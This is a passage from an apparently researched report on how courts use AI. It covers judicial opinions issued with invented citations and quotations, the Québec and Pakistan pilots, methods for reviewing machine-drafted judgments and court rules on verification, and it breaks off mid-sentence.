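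Canadian judgments are hard to translate partly because Québec's private law comes from the French civil law tradition and the other provinces use common law, so translators sometimes have to paraphrase a term that the other language lacks. Chief Justice Richard Wagner raised an objection that better software would not remove. He said that translations of the old decisions could never be official because the judges who wrote those decisions are no longer there. An accurate translation of a judgment, like one of a treaty, can still lack authority.

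The Supreme Court of Canada has chosen a much smaller project. A committee of experts recommended 24 important decisions for translation, and the court published the first, *Roncarelli v. Duplessis*, in October 2025, according to its *First completed translation from decisions rendered prior to 1970* (2025). In June 2026 the Federal Court ruled that the law does not require translations of the rest. L'Écho de Laval's *Traduction des jugements de la Cour suprême* reported in September that the group that brought the case has appealed.

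Translating new judgments also raises a confidentiality problem. Québec now requires some English rulings to be released together with a French version, so a translator has to see them before the parties do. One Québec judge called the idea of giving a sensitive draft to software "alarming, to say the least". The Superior Court of Québec (2026) nevertheless included a translation tool in a pilot project with 22 judges.

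### Treaty text has hardly been tested

The only direct test on treaties described in this research is from 2008. Kit and Wong, whose work Abdelaal and Al Sawi summarise, ran four European treaties, a UN document and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through six online translation programs and found the quality far from satisfactory. Those programs are long out of date, and the researchers measured quality with BLEU, a score that would barely change if a program wrote "should" where the treaty has "shall".

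In Egypt's speech, the speaker referred to Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which prohibits forcible transfers of people from occupied territory. The transcript has "Force transfers", and in Google's Arabic translation, Article 49 prohibits transfers *of force*, as if it were about moving troops or power. Elsayed quotes this sentence because of a misplaced pronoun and does not include the mistranslated prohibition among the 17 errors she identifies.

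Comparing a model's translation of one authentic version of a treaty with another can give misleading results. The model may reproduce the official wording of a well-known treaty from memory, and the official versions can differ from each other. The ICJ's Statute, for example, has *doivent être prises* in French and "ought to be taken" in English, so a program that correctly translated the French as "must be taken" would be marked wrong. Researchers could avoid both problems by using newly drafted clauses, if lawyers marked in advance which words create a duty and checked whether each one kept its meaning in translation.

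## Errors that reached issued judgments

The error rates in the earlier sections come from tests, where the model's output had no legal force. Courts have also issued some faulty texts as real decisions. Most of the errors in these decisions are invented or misattributed citations and quotations, which a lawyer can look up, but one order also listed people and organisations unconnected to the case.

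### Two drafts that skipped review

CorMedix, a New Jersey drug company, spent years seeking US approval for DefenCath, a solution that reduces catheter infections. Investors sued, alleging that the company had misled them about problems at the Spanish factory that was to make the drug. CorMedix asked the federal court to dismiss the case, and Judge Julien Neals refused on 30 June 2025.

Three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to Neals about errors in his opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) reprints part of their letter. The opinion said that courts had refused to dismiss three earlier cases when they had in fact dismissed them, which made the cases look like better support for his ruling than they were. It also contained numerous quotations that were not in the decisions it cited for them. Lawyers had already raised these problems in another investors'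 lawsuit in the same federal district.

The opinion attributed two more quotations to the defendants, which Grassley (2025), the US senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, set out in a letter to Neals. In one, CorMedix's chief executive supposedly claimed that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", but the sources that the opinion cited contain no such statement. This is worse than a wrong case citation because the lawsuit is about what the company told investors, and an invented statement could supply the lie that the investors have to prove.

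Neals withdrew the opinion the day after he received the lawyers' letter. In October, Neals (2025) explained that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone, against the rules of his chambers and the law school. His staff normally reviewed every draft several times, but the court issued this early draft by mistake.

In his replacement opinion of 19 August, *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* (2025), Neals again refused to dismiss the case. A footnote on page 10 acknowledges that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". Grassley overlooked this footnote when he complained that the replacement did not mention the first opinion. The footnote does not mention ChatGPT or identify the errors, so a lawyer who had already relied on the first opinion would not learn from it which passages were wrong.

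The second case began on 20 July 2025, when Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Both sides noticed errors in his order, as Corder (2025), in *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law*, reported. The state attorney general's office, which was defending the law, consulted the plaintiffs and asked the judge to correct four kinds of error:

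- The order listed plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case. The legal blog Abusive Discretion names two of the supposed plaintiffs, the Mississippi Library Association and the Delta Sigma Theta sorority.
- It included allegations that the plaintiffs had not made in their current complaint or that had no support in the evidence.
- It quoted words from the state law that are not in the law.
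- It relied on written testimony from four people whose statements were not in the case file.

Wingate replaced the order the next day. The new version still carried the filing date of 20 July, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*. The state then asked him to restore the original to the docket (the public list of documents in a case) and explain what had happened. He refused on 1 August, attributing the problems to "clerical errors". In a letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) contrasted this with another of the judge's cases, in which the court had required a lawyer to explain under oath how citations to non-existent authorities got into a brief.

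Wingate explained in October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together public information from the docket, and that the court had then posted an early draft instead of the final order. He called this "a lapse in human oversight" (Wingate, 2025). By then he had extended the block on parts of the law until the end of the case (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). In both cases, the side that won under the faulty text also won the next ruling. That makes it less likely that the errors decided the outcome, though each judge was reconsidering a question he had already answered.

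### What the two judges changed

Both judges already had several levels of review and software for checking citations, but the drafts skipped these checks. Neals had also banned generative AI for research and drafting, but had told his staff only orally. He has now put the ban in writing and strengthened his review process, though he gives no details. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. His staff also print all the cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft.

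Printed cases would have been useful in CorMedix, because a reader with the three earlier decisions could have seen that the courts had dismissed those claims. Printed cases would have helped much less with Wingate's own order, because the wrong parties, the misquoted law and the missing testimony did not involve case citations. To find those errors, the second clerk has to compare the draft with the case file and the statute, and Wingate does not say whether the review includes this comparison.

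Both judges blame the errors on the wrong version being issued, but neither describes a step that would prevent this. A court registry could, for example, refuse to post any opinion without a signed confirmation that the review is complete.

A judge who reads every draft carefully can still miss a language model's contribution, because opinions often start as someone else's text. In ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*, the former federal judge Shira Scheindlin explains that most judges discuss the issues with a law clerk, who then writes the first draft. The judge edits the draft knowing how the case should come out, and so is more likely to catch a wrong result than a false quotation that supports the right one.

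### Eleven wrong citations and a correct result

A South African court let a judgment's result stand even though neither side defended its citations. A divorced father had agreed to pay for his two children's private school. In November 2025 he asked the High Court in Johannesburg to let him move them to a cheaper school. An acting judge, a practising lawyer sitting temporarily, refused and ordered him to keep paying. The father wanted to appeal, which would normally have suspended the order. In a second judgment, the acting judge refused permission to appeal and kept the order in force in the meantime.

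That second judgment contained the errors. The father's lawyers found 11 of them shortly before the hearing of his appeal. The mother's lawyers agreed with the list, and a senior librarian at the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed it. Judge Opperman, one of the three appeal judges, also had a court researcher check it before the hearing. Her table of the errors is part of the appeal ruling by Wright (2026), in *FJL v TGO*, and has 12 entries:

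| Kind of error | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A real case with a wrong or confused reference | 8 | The reference for a dispute about security services leads to *Masako v Masako* |
| A wrongly attributed or altered quotation | 3 | A passage supposedly from *S v Smith* comes from two other judgments |
| A case that does not exist | 1 | *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA* |

A search for the names of the cited cases would expose only the last kind of error, the invented case. A reader who looked up *S v Smith* in the law reports would find a genuine case with the correct reference, and would have to read it to discover that the quoted passage is not there. The acting judge cited the invented case in five paragraphs.

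The judgment also stated that the mother's junior lawyer had supplied some of the references. Both legal teams agreed that none of the incorrect ones came from her. Opperman noted that the attribution had caused the lawyer much distress, because the court had in effect put on record that she had misled it. A false statement about who argued what can damage a person's career even when it does not affect the orders.

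Nobody has established that the acting judge used a model. Opperman considered AI the most plausible explanation for the invented case but made no finding, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond. She sent her ruling to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, because the commission that disciplines permanent judges has no clear authority over acting ones (Broughton, 2026, *Acting Judge Told to Explain Possible AI 'Hallucinations' in Judgment*).

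All three appeal judges dismissed the father's appeal on 31 July 2026, but for different reasons. Judge Wright, with whom Judge Mahosi agreed, saw no need to discuss AI. He held that the order was right because moving the children in the middle of a school year would harm them and their father could afford the fees. Judge Opperman thought the father was entitled to a decision based on real law, so she disregarded the faulty reasoning, applied the real cases herself and reached the same result.

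India's Supreme Court had taken a much stricter approach four weeks earlier. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*, which is quoted in Opperman, it held that a decision resting on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law" and should be set aside even if the false material made no difference to the result. The Indian rule gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, but it also makes the parties start again when they may have done nothing wrong. Under that rule, the children in the Johannesburg case could have lost their school places while a court reconsidered an order that all three appeal judges thought correct. Opperman's approach seems better where the appeal court has everything it needs to decide the case itself.

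### A prosecutor's draft becomes the court's order

In a Georgia case, the false citations came from the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie. Hannah Payne was serving life plus 13 years for chasing down and killing a driver, Kenneth Herring, after an alleged hit-and-run. She asked the trial court for a new trial. Leslie used AI software to write a brief opposing the request and then to draft the order refusing it. American judges often ask a lawyer to prepare a proposed order, and on 12 September 2025 the trial judge signed one based on Leslie's draft.

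Justices on Georgia's Supreme Court raised the problem when they heard Payne's appeal in March 2026. Leslie at first suggested that the citations were not in her version of the order, which she said had later been revised. The justices pointed out that her own earlier brief cited the same cases. A week after the court demanded a written explanation, she admitted using AI and not checking the citations.

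The Georgia Supreme Court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026) lists nine citations in the trial court's order that were invented or did not support the point they were cited for. Its footnotes identify two more, for a total of at least 11. Leslie also withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court, so the same set of unchecked texts reached the state's highest court after misleading the trial court.

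The trial judge may well have edited Leslie's draft, since it had 37 pages and the signed order had 33, according to Law&Crime. But a judge can shorten a draft without reading any of the cases it cites. *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reported Chief Justice Nels Peterson's remark that false citations do relatively little harm as long as judges read the cases. In this case a human judge adopted one side's false material, as models did in about 3% of the rulings in the planted-error experiment.

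On 5 May 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the order and told the trial court to write a new one, without false citations or a draft from either side. It also barred Leslie from practising before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of legal training before she could return. The ruling did not overturn Payne's conviction or decide whether she should have a new trial. Nearly eight months after the faulty order, Payne still had to wait for the lower court to decide the question again, unlike the father in Johannesburg.

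The Supreme Court urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully because a lawyer may have used AI to prepare them. In October 2026 the superior court of Cherokee County, also in Georgia, began requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in motions, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026). A disclosure would alert a judge to check a brief, but the judge would still have to check it. The requirement could also make a brief without a disclosure look safer than it is.

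### Leftover prompts and replies

In three other cases, readers learned that a judge had used a model because the decision still contained part of the exchange with it. This is stronger evidence of model use than most of the citation cases provide, but it does not by itself show an error in the facts, the charge or the sentence.

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, Argentina, convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two years and six months in prison. A phrase copied from ChatGPT showed that the judge had used it to write part of the ruling. In October the local appeal chamber annulled the conviction on its own initiative, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257* (2025). The chamber objected to the lack of human oversight and found that the judge had violated the defendant's right to a fair process. Another judge took over the case, and the province's highest court opened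 an ethics investigation. The database's summary does not mention any false statement in the ruling, so the chamber seems to have annulled the conviction because of how the judge produced the ruling.

**Minas Gerais, Brazil.** A judge's instruction to ChatGPT was left in a decision that acquitted a man accused of raping a 12-year-old girl. The OECD's *AI Use in Judicial Decision Leads to Acquittal in Child Rape Case* attributes the acquittal to AI in its headline, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Its machine-generated text describes the tool as rewriting parts of the decision, which a judge who had already decided to acquit could also have requested. The leftover instruction can show what the judge asked for, but not whether the verdict would have been different without the tool.

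A judge on a Spanish provincial court uploaded all the material in a case to ChatGPT, asked it questions while drafting the judgment and forgot to delete the questions. Reports disagree about the penalty. On 16 May 2026, apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* reported that Spain's General Council of the Judiciary had not yet decided. The official handling the disciplinary case had proposed a 15-day suspension and a 501-euro fine, while prosecutors wanted the case dropped. The OECD's *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence*, an undated, machine-generated summary, says the council fined the judge 1,000 euros.

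Both reports can be right if the council made its decision after mid-May. This is the likelier explanation because nobody had proposed 1,000 euros in May, so the figure in the OECD's summary is not simply the proposal mistaken for the decision. The judge was therefore probably fined 1,000 euros, and the summary contains no sign of a suspension. Readers who need certainty would have to find the council's own decision.

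The English accounts of these cases also contain the kind of translation error described in the previous section. In both reports from Spain, the judge drafts a "sentence", which suggests a punishment in English, but the Spanish word *sentencia* means a judgment. In the Argentine case, the offence is robbery in the incident database's summary but "simple theft" in a machine-translated news report on the same page. Argentine law separates *robo* (robbery) from *hurto* (theft) and punishes *robo* more heavily. If the summary is right, anyone who relied on the translated report would have the wrong charge.

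### How a court corrects its judgment

A court's power to repair a judgment depends on whether the text misrecords the decision or the decision itself was wrong. In US federal criminal cases, the main routes are these:

| Route | What it can correct | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical correction (Criminal Rule 36) | A text that fails to record what the judge decided | None |
| Correction of a clear error (Criminal Rule 35(a)) | An arithmetical, technical or other clear error in the sentence itself | 14 days after the judge announces the sentence |
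| Appeal | Errors of law or procedure that affected the result | Usually 14 days for the defendant and 30 for the prosecution |

Suppose a federal judge announces a sentence of 14 months in prison and a $3,000 fine, and the drafting software leaves the fine out of the written judgment. Federal courts generally follow the announced sentence when it conflicts with the written one, so the defendant still owes the fine. The judge can add it to the written judgment under Rule 36, even years later. Until then, the officials who collect fines may not know about it.

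Under Criminal Rule 32.2, a judge must make sure at sentencing that the defendant knows about any confiscation of property, and must include it in the written judgment. If the judgment leaves it out, the court can correct the omission at any time under Rule 36.

If the judge reads the sentence from a model-written script that leaves out the fine, the written judgment matches what the judge announced, so there is no clerical error. The judge can use Rule 35(a), but only within 14 days and only for a clear error, such as leaving out a mandatory penalty. A judge who merely forgot an optional fine probably can't add it. The same software error may therefore be correctable at any time if it affected only the paperwork, but for only 14 days if it affected the hearing.

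If the 14 days have passed, the prosecution has to appeal. In *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008), a trial court had imposed a prison term 15 years below the legal minimum. Only the defendant appealed, but the appeal court added the 15 years anyway. The US Supreme Court held that the appeal court had no power to do so. If a judge wrongly omits a penalty and the prosecution doesn't notice in time, the omission can become permanent.

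A model can also add a penalty that the judge never announced. The announced sentence again generally prevails, and the defendant can ask the court to delete the addition. This protects the defendant only if they or their lawyer remember what the judge said and compare it with the written judgment.

These distinctions make Wingate's word "clerical" a poor fit. He later explained that he meant a failure to confirm information, rather than an error in the core legal reasoning or the result. Courts normally use the word for a slip in recording a decision, such as typing 41 months for 14, whereas testimony that does not exist is a fault in the grounds for the decision. The label made little practical difference because Wingate's order was interim, as was Neals's opinion, and a US federal court can revise an interim order at any time before the final judgment. If they had been final judgments,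 the losing side would have had to challenge them by a deadline.

### Why the known cases cannot give an error rate

Every case with false citations came to light because someone had a reason to check. CorMedix faced a large claim from its investors, the father in Johannesburg could pay for senior lawyers, and the state's legal department defended the Mississippi law. In Georgia, Supreme Court justices spotted the problem in a murder appeal. Most judgments get far less attention. A tenant who loses a 900-euro dispute and has no lawyer or appeal is unlikely to look up the cases the court cited.

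Nobody knows how many judgments courts have issued with a model's help, or how many of those anyone has checked, so we cannot calculate a failure rate from the known cases. The United States has no national count of failures even in lawyers' filings, which have had much more attention. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal courts, told the Senate that it had heard of judges taking action over filings in which AI use was in question, but did not systematically track such cases nationally.

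A rise in reported cases would be hard to interpret for the same reason. Models might be making more errors, more judges might be using models, or more lawyers might be checking judgments for errors.

None of the judgments described here omitted a penalty or an appeal notice, or convicted someone of the wrong offence, because of a model. That is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because people are much quicker to blame a model for an invented case. Scheindlin was almost certain that AI was behind the two withdrawn opinions before either judge confirmed it, because she knew of no human in a judge's chambers who had ever invented a case or a quotation. Clerks, however, have always left out lines and mistyped numbers. If software left Lind's fine out of her judgment, a court that noticed would probably assume a person had made the mistake and correct it without asking who or what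 had written the draft.

The court might never discover the error. Lind would have no reason to complain about a fine she did not have to pay. Berg would still get his 8,600 euros, and the office that collects fines would receive an operative part that looked complete.

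## How judges and court staff check machine-written text

Judges Neals and Wingate each tightened their review process after a faulty draft went out under their name. Whether extra review helps depends on which texts the reviewer compares and how much time they have.

### Reading in both directions

False statements and omissions need different checks, so a proper review takes two readings: the draft against the source text, then the source text and the legal requirements against the draft. Suppose a tool drafts Lind's judgment from the judge's notes and makes four mistakes:

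| Item | Judge's notes or the law | Draft | Reading that finds the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on letting property | None | Two years | Draft against source |
| Compensation to Berg | 8,600 euros | 6,800 euros | Either |
| Fine | 3,000 euros | Missing | Source against draft |
| Appeal notice | Required by law | Missing | Source against draft, if the reader's list includes it |

A judge's notes rarely mention the appeal notice, so a court needs a standing list of required items for each type of judgment.

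Checking a draft against its source is easier than checking the source for material the draft left out. For the first check, the reader looks up the names, dates and amounts in each sentence and stops at the end of the draft. For the second, the reader has to decide which parts of the source matter. That takes a few minutes with ten lines of notes, but with a two-page summary of a 400-page case file it means reading the file, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. A busy judge will be tempted to skip this check, and the draft won't show whether it was done.

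Translations are easier to check for gaps because the two texts follow the same order, so someone who knows both languages can compare them sentence by sentence and notice a dropped clause.

The checker should read the list of orders before the draft, because someone who starts with a draft containing six orders may assume those six are the complete set.

### How well people check court papers on their own

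A model's error rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often people make the same errors. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County that had ended in a default judgment, which a creditor can win when the debtor does not respond. No debtor is there to point out mistakes in the creditor's papers, so court staff have to find them. They spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

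Trained law students reviewed every file three times, with a different student each time, and the majority view counted. They found that:

- 4% of the cases had a defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt that was too old or missing proof that the creditor owned it
- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount
- 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before the court gave judgment.

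The court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, so a 4% rate would mean more than a thousand judgments a year that it should not have given. The estimate is rough because the 4% comes from only seven or eight cases out of 188, and the true rate could easily be half or double that.

The audit shows how often people overlook errors or omissions in a file, but not how often a clerk leaves a fine out of a criminal judgment or types 41 months instead of 14. A court could measure that by comparing several hundred written judgments with recordings of the hearings. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether a drafting tool that omitted one fine in 200 would be better or worse than the people who now do the job.

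### Experiments on relying on a model

Worledge and colleagues also tested whether a model could help with these checks. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed real debt cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Some worked alone, and others used an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that recommended a finding on whether each requirement was met and quoted supporting passages from the file.

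Students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement than students working alone, and about a quarter faster. One requirement involved comparing two amounts, because the amount in the creditor's final request must not exceed the amount in its original complaint. Students with the assistant caught 94% of these mismatches, compared with 61% for students working alone, but according to the paper this difference comes from only one or two cases. Students with the assistant caught slightly fewer errors in the debtor's address (63% against 68%).

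The students sometimes relied on the assistant too much. They corrected most of its wrong recommendations but accepted some on points that unaided students got right. The benefit of its correct recommendations outweighed this loss.

Students with and without the model worked from an explicit checklist, which may have helped as much as the model did. Students without the model rejected 8 of 11 requests with a defect that should have prevented judgment. Among 92 requests that the researchers sampled before knowing the outcome, six had such a defect, and the court had rejected none of them. The checklist cannot explain the whole difference, because the students also had more than twice as much time as the court.

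An earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students suggests that tools work better when they send readers back to the source. As Worledge and colleagues describe it, AI highlighting cut the time students needed to work through a legal complaint by 30%, with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

Effort also affects whether people correct a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Restoring an argument that a draft judgment left out takes more work than correcting a figure from 6,800 to 8,600, because it means going back to the file and writing a paragraph.

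Much less is known about how judges respond to AI advice. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions and found that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Much of this research concerns risk scores, which predict, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge can ignore a score more easily than a finished draft that only needs a signature.

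None of these studies gave judges a draft judgment that omitted a fine and counted how many signed it. That experiment would be fairly cheap, and courts could run it during ordinary training.

### The Québec pilot

Twenty-two volunteer judges of the Superior Court of Québec, about 11% of its bench, tried nine AI tools from 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026. Five of the tools looked up passages in the Civil Code, the Code of Civil Procedure, the Criminal Code, the bankruptcy statute and an internal handbook on family law. The other four translated text, revised it, corrected the format of citations and gave technical support.

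The court set up the tools to refuse requests to draft judgments, summarise long texts, interpret the law, write legal opinions or help with a decision. It also told judges to verify everything and reminded them at the start of each session. It acknowledged that such settings cannot stop a determined user. In the final survey, 6 of 19 judges said they had used the tools to summarise texts or documents, although these may have been short.

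The project team wrote 90 test questions, ten for each tool, and graded the answers itself. These are the results for the five legal reference tools:

| Tool | Exact quotation | Complete answers | Average score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code | 100% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Bankruptcy statute | 100% | 80% | 9.0 |
| Code of Civil Procedure | 100% | 70% | 8.9 |
| Criminal Code | 100% | 50% | 7.8 |
| Family law handbook | 100% | 40% | 7.0 |

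The quotations in all 50 answers matched the originals, but 19 answers were incomplete, so a judge who checked only the quotations would have missed the omissions. The first replies may have been even less complete, because the testers could ask a follow-up question when an answer left something out.

The citation tool scored a perfect 10 nine times and zero once, for inventing the first name of a journal article's author. These scores average 9.0, though the court reports 8.8. User approval of the tool was still 90.9%, and the court suggests that users may not notice such rare errors.

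The translator did best overall. On ten texts it averaged:

- 10 out of 10 for fidelity to meaning
- 10 for register and tone
- 9.9 for structure and punctuation
- 9.8 for cultural adaptation
- 9.6 for fluency
- 9.5 for consistent terminology, where one text scored 8.

Ten texts are too few to rule out serious errors. A translator that distorted one text in ten would still translate ten texts without a mistake about a third of the time.

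The grading was also subjective. The court notes that the person who wrote the questions judged the answers by their own expectations, and that the questions were idealised and simpler than those judges really ask. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing quotation with completeness than for predicting how often a tool will fail in practice.

The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations across all the tests and 893 sessions, and considers the problem marginal. But only the judge who held a conversation could see its history, so outside the tests the count depends on judges noticing and reporting errors.

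Judges disagreed about how much checking the tools' answers needed. Of the 19 who answered the final survey, 14 found the answers reliable enough for preparatory work. Nine agreed that they had to do significant verification before using an answer, six were neutral and four disagreed. Those four may have used the tools mainly for simple rewording, but the rules required them to verify everything. Four judges said the tools had sometimes pointed them in a wrong or misleading direction, and some worried that they would become less vigilant. The pilot did not measure how judges checked answers or how many errors they missed.

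Twelve of the 19 judges in the pilot recommended giving the tools to all the court's judges. The pilot had no control group, and all 19 had volunteered, so the court's other judges might be less enthusiastic.

The pilot also showed that test results can quickly go out of date. Shortly before the launch, an update of the underlying model from GPT-4.0 to GPT-4.1 changed the tools' behaviour so much that the team had to retest all of them, delaying the start by several weeks.

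### The Pakistani trial

A much larger trial took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups:

| Judges | AI tool | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | Six sessions on using the tool and verifying its answers |
| 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| 182 | No | The same general course |

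The tool, JudgeGPT, combined a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with a search of about 129,000 Pakistani court opinions and statutes. Its answers had footnotes that linked to the passages it had found.

The main result is a 6.3% rise in cases resolved. Court statistics were available only by district, so the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who received the tool and its training in the first wave, in March 2024. The share in the median district was about 20%, which meant about 1,848 more cases resolved a year compared with a district that had none, on top of an average of roughly 29,200.

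The figure does not come from a comparison of the three groups. The two smaller groups took their courses in 2025, after the period the court statistics cover, so the effect of the tool cannot be separated from the effect of the training.

The effect is also surprisingly large. If the trained 20% of judges produced the whole increase, each resolved about a third more cases (6.3% ÷ 0.20 ≈ 32%). But judges with the specific training sent only about 212 prompts each, most within 40 weeks. That is roughly five prompts a week, or one for every five cases, since the average judge decides 115 cases a month. Something else about the districts with many trained judges may have contributed, although these districts resembled the others at the start and the result held up in several statistical checks.

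One of the trial's two main measures of judgment quality was the number of appeals within the district courts per 1,000 resolved cases, which fell by less than 1%. It may take years to see how many of the judgments higher courts reverse. Appeals also reveal little about omissions that favour the defendant, such as a missing fine.

The other was a comparison of about 4,000 written opinions, which the researchers collected from the judges, who may have chosen their better ones. A GPT model compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and its training, and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 pairs. Their choices matched the model's 70.6% of the time, and each other's 73%.

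The model therefore predicted a lawyer's preference nearly as well as another lawyer would. But it compared opinions with each other and not with the case files, so it could rank a clear, well-argued opinion above another even if the first gave the wrong date or left out an order.

In about a fifth of their prompts, the judges asked the tool to do central parts of their work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input. The training stressed verification, but the paper does not report how often judges opened the footnotes. An IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University points out that the paper also gives no hallucination rate. The trial is good evidence that trained judges will use such a tool, but it provides little evidence of how many errors ended up in their judgments.

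### The Los Angeles pilot

About six civil judges in Los Angeles County are testing Learned Hand, a program that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California court can show the parties before making a final one. The judges must review and edit every AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The pilot will cost just over $300,000 and should run into early 2027.

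Starting with tentative rulings is sensible because both sides can read the text and object before the decision is final. The published account does not specify what the review must include, so a judge who read the draft quickly and changed one word would count as having reviewed and edited it. The company says its software checks every sentence against the cited sources, but the judge must still find anything the draft omits.

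The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, worries that a draft will influence judges before they have formed their own view. He has the same worry about drafts by human assistants. An anonymous county judge outside the pilot also feared that the draft would become a reference point even for a judge who rejected it. Judges could reduce this risk by writing down their provisional view before they open the draft.

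The parties may not know that a model wrote the first draft of a ruling. State rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI but do not require disclosure. A lawyer who knew might compare the ruling with the file more carefully.

### What court rules require

Most rules on judges' use of AI call for some kind of check, but few describe one:

| Rules | Is a check required? | Do they say how? |
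|---|---|---|
| Québec guidelines (2026) | Yes, though the guidelines are only recommendations | They list the records to go back to |
| English guidance (2025) | Yes | Against primary sources |
| US federal interim guidance (2025) | Recommended | Largely left to judges and courts |
| Los Angeles pilot | Yes, judges must review and edit | Not in the published account |
| EU AI Act | Human oversight of high-risk systems | No method for checking a text |

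Québec's guidelines are the most specific. The heads of the province's four courts signed the Superior Court's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, dated 31 August 2026. Under the guidelines, judges should independently verify all generated content against their notes, the recording, the transcript, the source document or the original decision, as appropriate. In an optional self-assessment, judges can check whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it.

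The guidelines advise judges not to use generative AI to write their reasons or orders, or to polish the language of a draft judgment. They do allow purely descriptive summaries of testimony or documents. They also warn that checking can take as much time as a tool saves, which is likely with a summary of a long file. However, the instruction to verify covers only "generated content", so a judge could follow it without looking for omissions.

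In the Cour supérieure du Québec's press release *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the four courts describe the guidelines as recommendations, needed particularly while judges have no authorised AI tool of their own. The pilot's report had recommended a wider rollout in April, but no such tool was available by the end of August. The pilot ran under an earlier document, the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework*, which requires users to verify generated content "rigorously".

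The current rules for England and Wales are in the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which replaced an April version on 8 October 2025. The guidance makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name, and it also covers clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. They must check AI output against primary sources, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025).

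Checking against the primary source works well for citations, because a judge can open the cited case. It is less clear how this applies to summaries, which the guidance treats as a potentially useful task for AI, as Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* notes. To check a summary of 300 pages this way, a judge would have to reread all 300, and a judge with time to do that would have little need for the summary.

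The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told the Senate in 2025 that its interim guidance recommends independent verification of all AI output and encourages courts to set their own policies. Judges who want more detail can consult unofficial guides, which do not bind courts. Five US judges and a professor wrote *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025). Five of the six later wrote another guide, published in August 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge's Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* (2026).

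The EU's AI Act is binding, but it mainly regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them. It classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Purely administrative tools generally fall outside this category. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses this tendency, which is called automation bias. A judge who is aware of it may still overlook a missing appeal notice.

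The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so a court planning to use such a system should check which date now applies.

The Council of Europe has drafted guidelines under which generative AI output never binds a court. This protects judges' freedom to reject a machine-written draft but does not help them find errors in it.

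None of the rules in the table, as published or reported, directs judges to list what a draft should contain before they read it. A court could add one sentence to its rules under which judges write down every order they made and every notice the law requires before opening the draft, then tick each one off as they find it.

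## Software that checks a text against its source

Software can compare every draft with its source, including the ones a busy judge would only skim. The errors it catches depend on how it compares them. A program can compare a short list of fields, such as the charge and the fine. A model can break the source into small facts and look for each one in the draft, or it can read both texts and report anything that seems wrong.

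Suppose a tool drafts Lind's judgment from the judge's decision, which was fraud, 14 months, a fine of 3,000 euros and the other orders. It produces this:

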